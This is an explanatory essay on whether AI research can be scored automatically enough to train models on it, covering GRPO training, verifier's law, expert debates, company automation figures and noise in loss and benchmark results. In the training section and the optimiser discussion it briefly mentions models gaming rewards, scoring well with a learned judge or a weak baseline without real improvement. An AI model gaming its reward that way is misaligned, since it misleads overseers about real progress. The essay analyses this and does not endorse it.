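# Is AI research and development a verifiable domain?

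## What a verifiable domain is and why AI research might be one

In machine learning, a verifiable domain is a kind of work in which a computer can score attempts reliably enough, and with little enough computing power, to train a model on the scores. Competition mathematics is the standard example, because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key. Much of programming also qualifies, because a program can run new code against a set of tests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved fastest at these two kinds of work.

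AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of designing, training and testing AI models, may be a third verifiable domain. If developers can train models to do this work using an automatic score, as they now do for mathematics, AI systems might do much of the research that produces their successors. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up AI progress. Other researchers think that the most important parts of the work have no such score.

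### How the training works

Researchers call the technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. An older way of training language models takes the reward from a second model trained to predict human ratings. RLVR replaces that second model with a verifier, usually a program that checks the attempt. In the simplest case, which *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) favours this change because a model can learn to score well with a learned judge without getting better at the task, and a check against the true answer avoids that risk. The check avoids it only to the extent that the check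 itself is hard to game.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) sets out its steps in order:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier scores every attempt.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average and computes a number called the advantage.
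4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The formula for the advantage of attempt i, whose score is r_i, is short:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. A cap limits how much one round of training can change the model, so that a single lucky group does not have too much effect. Four attempts are enough to show how the formula behaves.

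| Scores of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and training makes it much more likely. When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean, so the top of the fraction and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula is undefined. *Know What You Know* (2026) notes that implementations then set the advantage to zero. The model learns nothing from the group, however many of the attempts were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). DAPO, a popular variant of the algorithm, updates the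 model only on groups whose scores differ, according to *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026).

A pass/fail task is therefore useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a model solves a problem half the time, 87.5% of groups of four attempts will contain both a success and a failure. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, only about 4% of groups will, and the computing used on the rest is wasted. Partial credit helps because the model can still learn from differences in score when no attempt earns full marks, as in the last row of the table.

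Another weakness of the method is that it gives each attempt a single advantage and applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, as *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. Sound steps in a failed attempt therefore become less likely, as do the mistakes that made it fail. Repeated attempts can correct for this in a short algebra problem, but a research project may involve hundreds of decisions, and one score at the end gives little information about which of them mattered.

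### What makes a task verifiable

Two well-known statements of the idea that AI will master checkable work appeared in 2025. One is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, which starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law.

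The other statement is a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. He writes that to practice, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

Between them the two posts suggest five properties, and a task can have each to a greater or lesser degree:

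- It is objective: people agree on what a good result is.
- It is fast to check. Wei's standard is a few seconds per solution.
- It is cheap to check, so that developers can afford a great many attempts. Wei's own term is "scalable", meaning that many checks can run at once.
- The score is low in noise: it follows the real quality of the attempt closely.
- The score is graded, so that it ranks attempts and does more than pass or fail them.

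The GRPO formula can amplify measurement noise. Suppose four attempts are equally good, but a noisy measurement gives them 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Dividing their differences from the mean by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. These are as large as the advantages that real differences in quality would produce, so the model would learn from the noise.

People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing a way to check answers in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Someone does the hard work once, and every later check is quick. Much of the optimism about AI research comes from the hope that developers can prepare research problems this way.

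Verifier's law is a rule of thumb, and Wei offers no measurement of it. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, most of which were easy to check. But he also remarks that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few tasks on which the law could have failed. Karpathy's account of current models supports the law more directly. In the fuller text of his post, which MarketNews carries, he writes that models progress rapidly on verifiable tasks, possibly past the level of top experts, but lag on tasks that are creative or strategic or need common sense. He says progress on these has to come from imitating people or from generalisation, which nobody can count on.

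### The argument about AI research

Sceptics about rapid progress start from this unevenness. Their case, and the reply to it, run as follows:

1. RLVR improves models chiefly at work that a program can score.
2. Most valuable work, such as running a company or winning an election, is open-ended, and no program can score it well.
3. So RLVR will not by itself produce AI that matches people at most work.
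4. The reply accepts all this, but holds that AI needs to master only one field, AI research.
5. A program can check the results of AI research.
6. Training on those checks produces good researchers.
7. Good automated researchers will produce AI that is capable at everything else, including the work that no program can score.

The last three lines are separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next. Programs might check research results well, but training on those checks might produce only narrow optimisers. Or the training might produce excellent AI researchers that still could not build a system fit to run a company.

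Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defends all three. In a 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he called AI R&D "pretty verifiable". He means small, self-contained tasks, such as asking a model to train a much smaller model on eight chips and scoring it on the result. He thinks the field suits training better than mathematics does in one respect, which corresponds to the graded score among the five properties. A mathematician often cannot tell whether a proof is close, but someone trying to reach a given training loss (a measure of a model's prediction error) twice as fast can see when they are halfway. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other.

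In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, describes AI research as work like optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces. He says that much of it is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". If so, AI research can be checked in the same ways that made coding so suitable for training AI. Ball asks readers to share this assumption and does not argue for it at length. But his list includes designing experiments, and tests can establish only that an experiment's code runs correctly, not that the experiment was worth running. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar objection, that there is "much more to 'solving' AI than coding alone". It points out that past advances often paired a new method with new data, as when the image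 collection ImageNet came together with AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it.

The fullest case against easy verification comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open language models. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he granted that parts of the work have simple checks, such as whether the loss goes down, but denied that these parts limited progress. He contrasted AI research with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose entire world was the game. AI research, in his view, is not a closed system and depends on looking through data and building intuitions. For example, when he worked on the model Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic data meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find, not something anyone could have reached by steadily improving a score.

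The example supports him only in part. Once the data existed, ordinary benchmarks could measure the gain, so the result was checkable. But the benchmark score gave nobody a reason to try that data. An automated system might find it without such a reason by trying thousands of datasets, if each trial took few enough resources.

A reader who considers a rapid intelligence explosion likely replied in the comments that AI 2027, the forecast Lambert was criticising, already assumes that the messy parts of research are hard. It allows roughly five years of unaided human work between AI that can do all the coding and AI that can do all the research. On that view, messiness delays automation but does not prevent it.

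By March 2026, Lambert had conceded in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI agents can already lower a model's test loss by themselves, and he expected AI to take over basic model research and optimisation. He still objected that agents do well on one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. He estimated that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. That figure is a practitioner's impression, but balancing several measures is a real problem for RLVR, which needs a single reward. Someone must decide how to weigh a gain in coding against a loss in writing before a program can score the two together.

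Greenblatt and Patel disagreed mainly about whether training on checkable tasks would produce good researchers. Patel's test case was scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The idea eventually led to better models, but seeing that benefit took far longer than seeing a small model's loss fall after a change to its settings. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that scaling laws are easy to explain once someone has found them. He thinks AI systems mainly lack taste and intuition about the details of experiments. He expects skill from small tasks to carry over to real research in a way that is "pretty good, but not amazing". He bases this forecast on an analogy with mathematics and admits that how well the skill will carry over is an open question. He estimates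 that AI systems in 2026 could match mediocre machine learning researchers, who are not much help.

Interviews with researchers show a similar split. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described a path much like Ball's, on which AI masters coding first and research soon after. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of these fifteen said the hard part is validation, because AI can generate any number of ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student argued that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, which would mean that there is no quick check for the best ideas.

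Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, saw none and expected AI to succeed through an enormous search over training choices. The company researchers have watched progress from the inside, but their employers profit from high expectations. We can't tell from this sample who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of their 25 participants through personal networks and referrals, and make no claim about what AI researchers as a whole believe. The interviews took place a year before the debate between Patel and Greenblatt, and models improved a good deal in between.

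All but two of the participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally once AI had automated AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) supposes that AI will automate AI research but denies that AI capable of everything else would soon follow. He argues that models get good at what they practise, and that most jobs offer them nothing to practise on. The internet holds plenty of writing about negotiation and politics but almost no record of the work itself, whereas a programmer's work is itself text. Simulations would not solve this, he argues, because researchers shut inside a data centre could not tell whether a simulated election resembled a real one.

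Automated researchers might invent a way for AI to learn any new job as it goes along, as people do. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems to try it on, so his objection is also about verification. Greenblatt expects AI to outperform people at every job, probably within a year of AI research being fully automated.

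## Which parts of AI research can be checked

AI research includes both Greenblatt's small tasks with numerical results and Lambert's search for useful data, so a single verdict on whether the field is verifiable would hide considerable differences between its parts.

### The six phases

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has published a classification of the work in AI R&D. OpenAI used it to sort the jobs its researchers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists six phases. This table uses Epoch's phases, and the checks, times and costs are rough estimates.

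| Phase | What would count as a check | Time | Cost | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether the chosen direction led to better models | Months to years | The whole programme | What the rejected directions would have produced |
| Design: research ideas and engineering plans | Build the experiment, run it and measure the result | Hours to weeks | One chip for an hour, up to a large part of a data centre | Whether a bad result came from the idea or from careless execution |
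| Build: code and datasets | For code, tests and timing; for a dataset, training a model on it | Seconds to hours for code, hours to weeks for data | Very little for code, a training run for data | Bugs that no test covers; code that colleagues cannot follow |
| Run: training, evaluation, hardware, serving | Whether the job finished, stayed stable and kept the chips busy | Minutes to weeks | Little, because the job is running anyway | A run that finishes normally with the wrong settings |
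| Analyse: experiments, models, outside work | Repeat the calculation, or test the explanation with a new experiment | Minutes to repeat, days or more for an experiment | Little to repeat, a training run or more for an experiment | A correct calculation with a wrong explanation attached |
| Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions | Compare each statement with the records | Minutes | Little, plus a reader's time | Whether the summary left out the thing that mattered |

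Nobody can score a design until someone has built and run it, so checking a design takes at least as many resources as those two phases. The building phase includes some of the easiest work to check and some of the hardest. A program can test a new function in seconds, but evaluating a new dataset requires training a model on it.

Analyses also vary in how easily they can be checked. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to find out why. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found a debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This diagnosis can be checked almost perfectly, because the jobs crash with the option on and run with it off. Lambert's finding that instruction-following data made Tülu 3 better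 at mathematics is harder to check. It would take another training run without the data to see whether the gain disappears, and even that would not explain why the data helped.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division, between the work of research scientists and that of research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and choose between ideas, while engineers write code, fix bugs and monitor experiments. Engineering is usually easier to check, but there are exceptions. The report, which covers a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, counts building simulated environments for AI training as engineering, and the quality of an environment is hard to judge until a model has trained in it. One company employee at the workshop had used AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, but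 we can't tell from the number alone how many were good.

### Three tasks compared

Speeding up training code is about as checkable as research gets. Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and its job is to make the code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A rewrite counts only if it passes the same correctness checks as the original, and the score is a simple ratio:

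speed-up = running time of the original code / running time of the new code

This score has all five properties that Wei and Karpathy's posts suggest. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Code that originally took an hour would run in about 20 minutes with the first speed-up and in just over a minute with the second. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times, and it calls the newer models superhuman at this part of research.

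That seems fair for this test, though it is easy to read too much into the number. The number depends on how wasteful the original code was, and engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Anthropic's largest models. The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest target, and we don't know how far a person could get in a month. Anthropic also set the goal and the measure in advance, and choosing these is part of the work in ordinary research.

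The quality of a data mixture can also be measured, but this takes much more computation. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from many sources, and developers must decide how much of each source to include. The obvious check is to train a model on each candidate mixture and compare the models' losses. With five sources and shares set in steps of ten percentage points, there are 1,001 possible mixtures. If each test needed eight chips for two hours, testing them all would take about 16,000 chip-hours, and random variation between runs could still hide small differences between mixtures.

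Even then, the answer would hold only for small models. Suppose one source is a collection of textbooks containing 10 billion tokens, and the best mixture in the small tests gives it a 20% share. A test run on 10 billion tokens draws 2 billion from the textbooks and never repeats a page. A full run on 10 trillion tokens would need 2 trillion, so the model would go through every textbook 200 times, and the small test can't show whether that much repetition is a good idea.

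Someone also has to choose which text to measure the loss on, since a model trained on a mixture full of code will tend to do well on code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies compare their models by pre-training loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomed the idea but noted that the result changes with the dataset and with how a model splits text into tokens. He also noted that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training, which pre-training loss does not measure. The mixture with the lowest loss may therefore not produce the best finished model.

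A company can't check its choice of next year's research programme in time for the result to be useful. It can see only after a year whether its models improved, and even then it can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from that choice. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes a similar problem with using the capabilities of new models to measure AI's contribution to research. This measure always lags, because the capabilities must first appear in a model, and the analyst must then separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers and extra computing power.

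To train a model on this choice with GRPO, a developer would need several copies of the company, each with the same staff and chips, following different plans for a year.

Developers can break a research programme into experiments and check each one. But even if every experiment succeeds, the programme can still be the wrong choice if a different set of experiments would have led to more progress.

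Anthropic doubts that this gap would slow progress as much as one might expect. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it argues, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which AI is already good at. OpenAI is more cautious and expects the hardest tasks to automate to fill more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks as agents take over the easier ones. Both views can hold for a while, since a company can speed up a great deal before it runs out of work to give to agents.

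### Whether agents succeed where checks are easy

If training helps most with checkable work, agents should do best in the phases of research where checks are quick and easy. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. For its September report, an AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This is a reasonable way to measure success, but it means that the work that was hardest to check was the most likely to be excluded.

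OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026, found that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates count only successes without human intervention. That standard is demanding, since in the September report people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

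The rise may not all be due to better models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. As people learn what a tool is good at, they may stop asking for things it gets wrong. They may also give it harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

The November report also gives success rates by type of work from August to October. The rates for technical questions and for environments come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

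| Kind of work | Success without intervention | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | Compare the warnings with what happened to the run |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Try the answer |
| Launching training runs | 35% | See whether the run starts, and with the right settings |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Train or test models in them |
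| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | Run tests and measure speed |

Some of this fits the theory. Monitoring has a clear outcome and can be tested on old training runs, because developers already know which ones failed. Building environments is hard to check, and agents are poor at it.

Agents did worse at inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, than at anything else in the table. This is not what checkability would predict, because a program can test whether the answers are right and measure how quickly they arrive. The work should be nearly as checkable as speeding up training code. Launching a training run also has a visible outcome, often within minutes, but agents managed it only about a third of the time.

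The broader categories don't support the theory either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure has the lowest rate even though it has the firmest checks of the three.

One likely reason is that strict checks expose failures. Serving code that breaks one requirement in twenty visibly fails, while a summary with one wrong statement in twenty may pass because the reader doesn't notice the error. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The high rate for communication may therefore be partly due to lenient grading.

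The tasks also differ in difficulty. Watching a training run may require only a few correct observations, whereas code that serves a model has to work with a large existing system, on many chips, under heavy use. Such a system is hard to reproduce in a training environment, so a developer's models may have had little practice at this work even if the developer can check it well. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these explanations contributes.

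The table shows only how good agents are now, so its figures also don't test verifier's law directly. A fairer test would measure agents on each kind of work over time, at constant difficulty, to see whether they improved fastest on the work that is easiest to check.

The 25% at OpenAI and the 52-fold speed-up at Anthropic contrast sharply, though both involve making AI software run well. The companies' models differ, and so do the tasks. Anthropic's test has one small program, a fixed goal and an agreed measure. Everyday work is often not specified this fully. For example, an engineer who asks for a change to a serving system may not have written down everything the change must not break.

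Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks mislead forecasters because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear requests and faulty tools.

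Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. Even if the companies' own staff were ten times faster, benchmarks would still overstate task length by a factor of three or four. So the gap is probably real, but smaller than in his headline numbers.

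### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures how much of the work AI does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. The levels that matter most are AL3 and AL4, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) defines. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

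By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was collaboration. None was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

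By this index, Anthropic's staff are now willing to hand over most of a task to AI in about a quarter of the work. They would presumably be less willing if they had no way to catch mistakes. But a high level on this scale does not mean that the work is checkable or correct, because the index would be the same whether the person supervising the task tested the work, read it carefully or hardly checked it at all.

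Using Claude to grade Claude's role is an obvious weakness. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The same problem affects Anthropic's figure of a 76% success rate for Claude on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, because a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. OpenAI's classifier is also an AI system.

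AI judges can be far too generous. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard, and its developers compared AI judges with human evaluators. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026) reports that the AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8, although it ranked the models correctly. The projects included architecture and 3D design, where a judge must open the files in specialist software, so the error may well be smaller for code. Still, this is a reason to trust the direction of the companies' figures more than their exact size.

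Anthropic's speed-up series doesn't depend on an AI judge, because the score is based on measured time. But Anthropic chose the test, ran it and published the results itself, as it did with the index. Toner and colleagues complained in January 2026 that almost everything outsiders know about the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more since. Naam still criticises Anthropic for giving less detail than OpenAI and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a review of Anthropic's internal data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor these measurements themselves.

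## When a lower loss or a higher benchmark score counts as progress

Researchers usually check a new design or dataset by running an experiment that produces a number. Suppose an agent changes the recipe for training a small language model, and the validation loss (the model's loss on text it didn't train on) falls from 3.284 to 3.280. Counting this as progress towards better AI requires four inferences: that the change lowers the loss on average and not only in this run, that it would do the same for a large model, that the lower loss would make the model better at tasks, and that people would find the better model more useful. Each inference can be wrong even when the agent is honest and the code has no bugs.

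A difference of 0.004 looks too small to matter, but researchers care about such differences because loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power. The usual approximation is a power law, in which L is the loss, C is the compute and α is a small number:

L ∝ C^(−α)

A small percentage change in loss then corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of α go as low as 0.05, which makes a 2% change in loss equivalent to a 40% change in compute. At that α, the agent's gain of about 0.12% of the loss would be equivalent to about 2.4% of the compute. Thirty such gains would halve the compute needed to reach a given loss, if they were all real and all added up.

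### From one run to the average run

Two runs of the same training recipe end with different losses because the training program picks the model's starting values at random and shuffles the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on the same 200 million tokens, and the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The standard deviation was still above 0.007 when only the starting values or only the data order varied, so controlling one source of randomness removes very little of this seed noise.

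Suppose the agent's set-up is steadier, with a standard deviation s of 0.003. If the agent runs the old and the new recipe n times each and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

standard error = s × √(2/n)

The table applies this to the gain of 0.004, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and that the agent already knows s.

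| Runs of each recipe | Standard error | The gain in standard errors | Chance that a useless change shows a gain this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0042 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 3.0 | 0.1% |

An agent that tried 100 useless changes, with one run each, would find about 17 that seemed at least this good. With five runs each, it would find about two but would use five times the compute. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise. With the 300-million-parameter model's standard deviation of 0.008, the agent would need more than 30 runs of each recipe to bring the standard error down to 0.002.

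*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that repeated runs are uncommon in comparisons of pre-training methods, and that two recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion parameters used a single run per method. The paper itself used three seeds (random starting points) for nearly every comparison, because its aim was to show that a method brought no gain. At the largest of its three training budgets, its results ruled out any improvement above 0.0003. Noise evidently differs a great deal between set-ups, so developers have to measure it in their own before they can interpret a score.

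Benchmark scores are usually noisier than loss. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmark scores had standard deviations of up to two percentage points across billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a slightly larger model, although results on the common-sense test HellaSwag and on a measure based on loss were fairly stable.

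The error bars usually quoted for a benchmark don't include the variation between training runs. They show how much a score would change if the test had contained different questions, which is about 3.4 points either way for a test of 1,000 questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes using single runs, then retrained one recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. The paper concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for it to measure.

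Even a single finished model can score differently each time it takes a test, because its answers vary. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times on the same mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so a model with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly would have a standard deviation of nine points from luck alone. Removing this noise takes less compute, since it requires more attempts at the test but no more training.

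Some gains recur when training is repeated with different random seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on real text. For each category of task, the effect had the same sign in all three seeds, and the gains on two tests remained large. But the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A single run would not have shown which of these results were reliable.

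### From a small model to a large one

Repeated runs show only that a change helps at the size tested. Developers want to know whether it will also help a model that costs thousands of times as much to train, and research on optimisers shows how hard this is to predict. An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters. AdamW has been the standard for years, and many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

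*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with the settings of each carefully tuned. Much of the alternatives' claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) taken from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing that one setting let AdamW train a small model up to twice as fast. An agent rewarded for beating a baseline could likewise succeed just by tuning its own method better than the baseline.

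Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and that the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster optimisers no longer produced better benchmark scores. Models trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 67.0%, and those trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%. The ranking of optimisers can also change late in training, so researchers who stop runs early to save compute can choose the wrong one.

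Qiu and colleagues argue that the advantage doesn't have to shrink. They used rules derived from theory to adjust the learning rate and other settings as the model grew, and three alternatives, including Muon, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Developers have since trained trillion-parameter models using Muon, which suggests they think it worthwhile but doesn't show how much compute it saves. If Qiu and colleagues are right, an automatic test that kept the settings fixed as models grew would reject an optimiser that works well at larger sizes once its settings are adjusted.

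Small tests can also undervalue ideas that pay off mainly at large scale. An earlier analysis estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known innovations from small models to measure what each contributed. Even with generous allowances for what they couldn't test, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

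They think the rest comes mostly from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Their main example is the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate the advantage at about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models and extrapolate to 352 times for 2023.

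Their other example is the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small experiments that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. The mistake made little difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but it led developers to train several large models on too little text.

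A small test would still have accepted the Transformer, since an eightfold gain is hard to miss. The greater danger is an idea that does nothing at small scale, or makes the model slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example of such an idea, so here is an invented one. Measure compute in multiples of a small test, and count only the part of the loss that better training could remove:

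old method: C^(−0.05)

new method: 1.05 × C^(−0.06)

In the small test C is 1, so the new method is 5% worse and the agent gets no reward for it. The two methods perform equally at about 130 times the compute. At a million times the compute, the old method would need six times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. Repeating the small test would only make the agent more certain that the idea was bad. Seed noise averages out over thousands of training attempts, but the small test underrates ideas like this one every time, so training on its score would teach a model to avoid them.

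It is uncertain how common scale-dependent innovations are. Most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help about equally at every scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation, and better tuning might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. Still, if the most valuable ideas depend on scale, automated researchers will need large experiments to find them and large training runs to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise argues that a large improvement in algorithms may bring little benefit until developers have enough compute to use it.

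Gundlach and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Greenblatt's claim that improvements in machine learning tend to add up. If the separate gains from the changes they tested had multiplied, training would have become 21.7 times more efficient, but all the changes together made it only 7.9 times more efficient.

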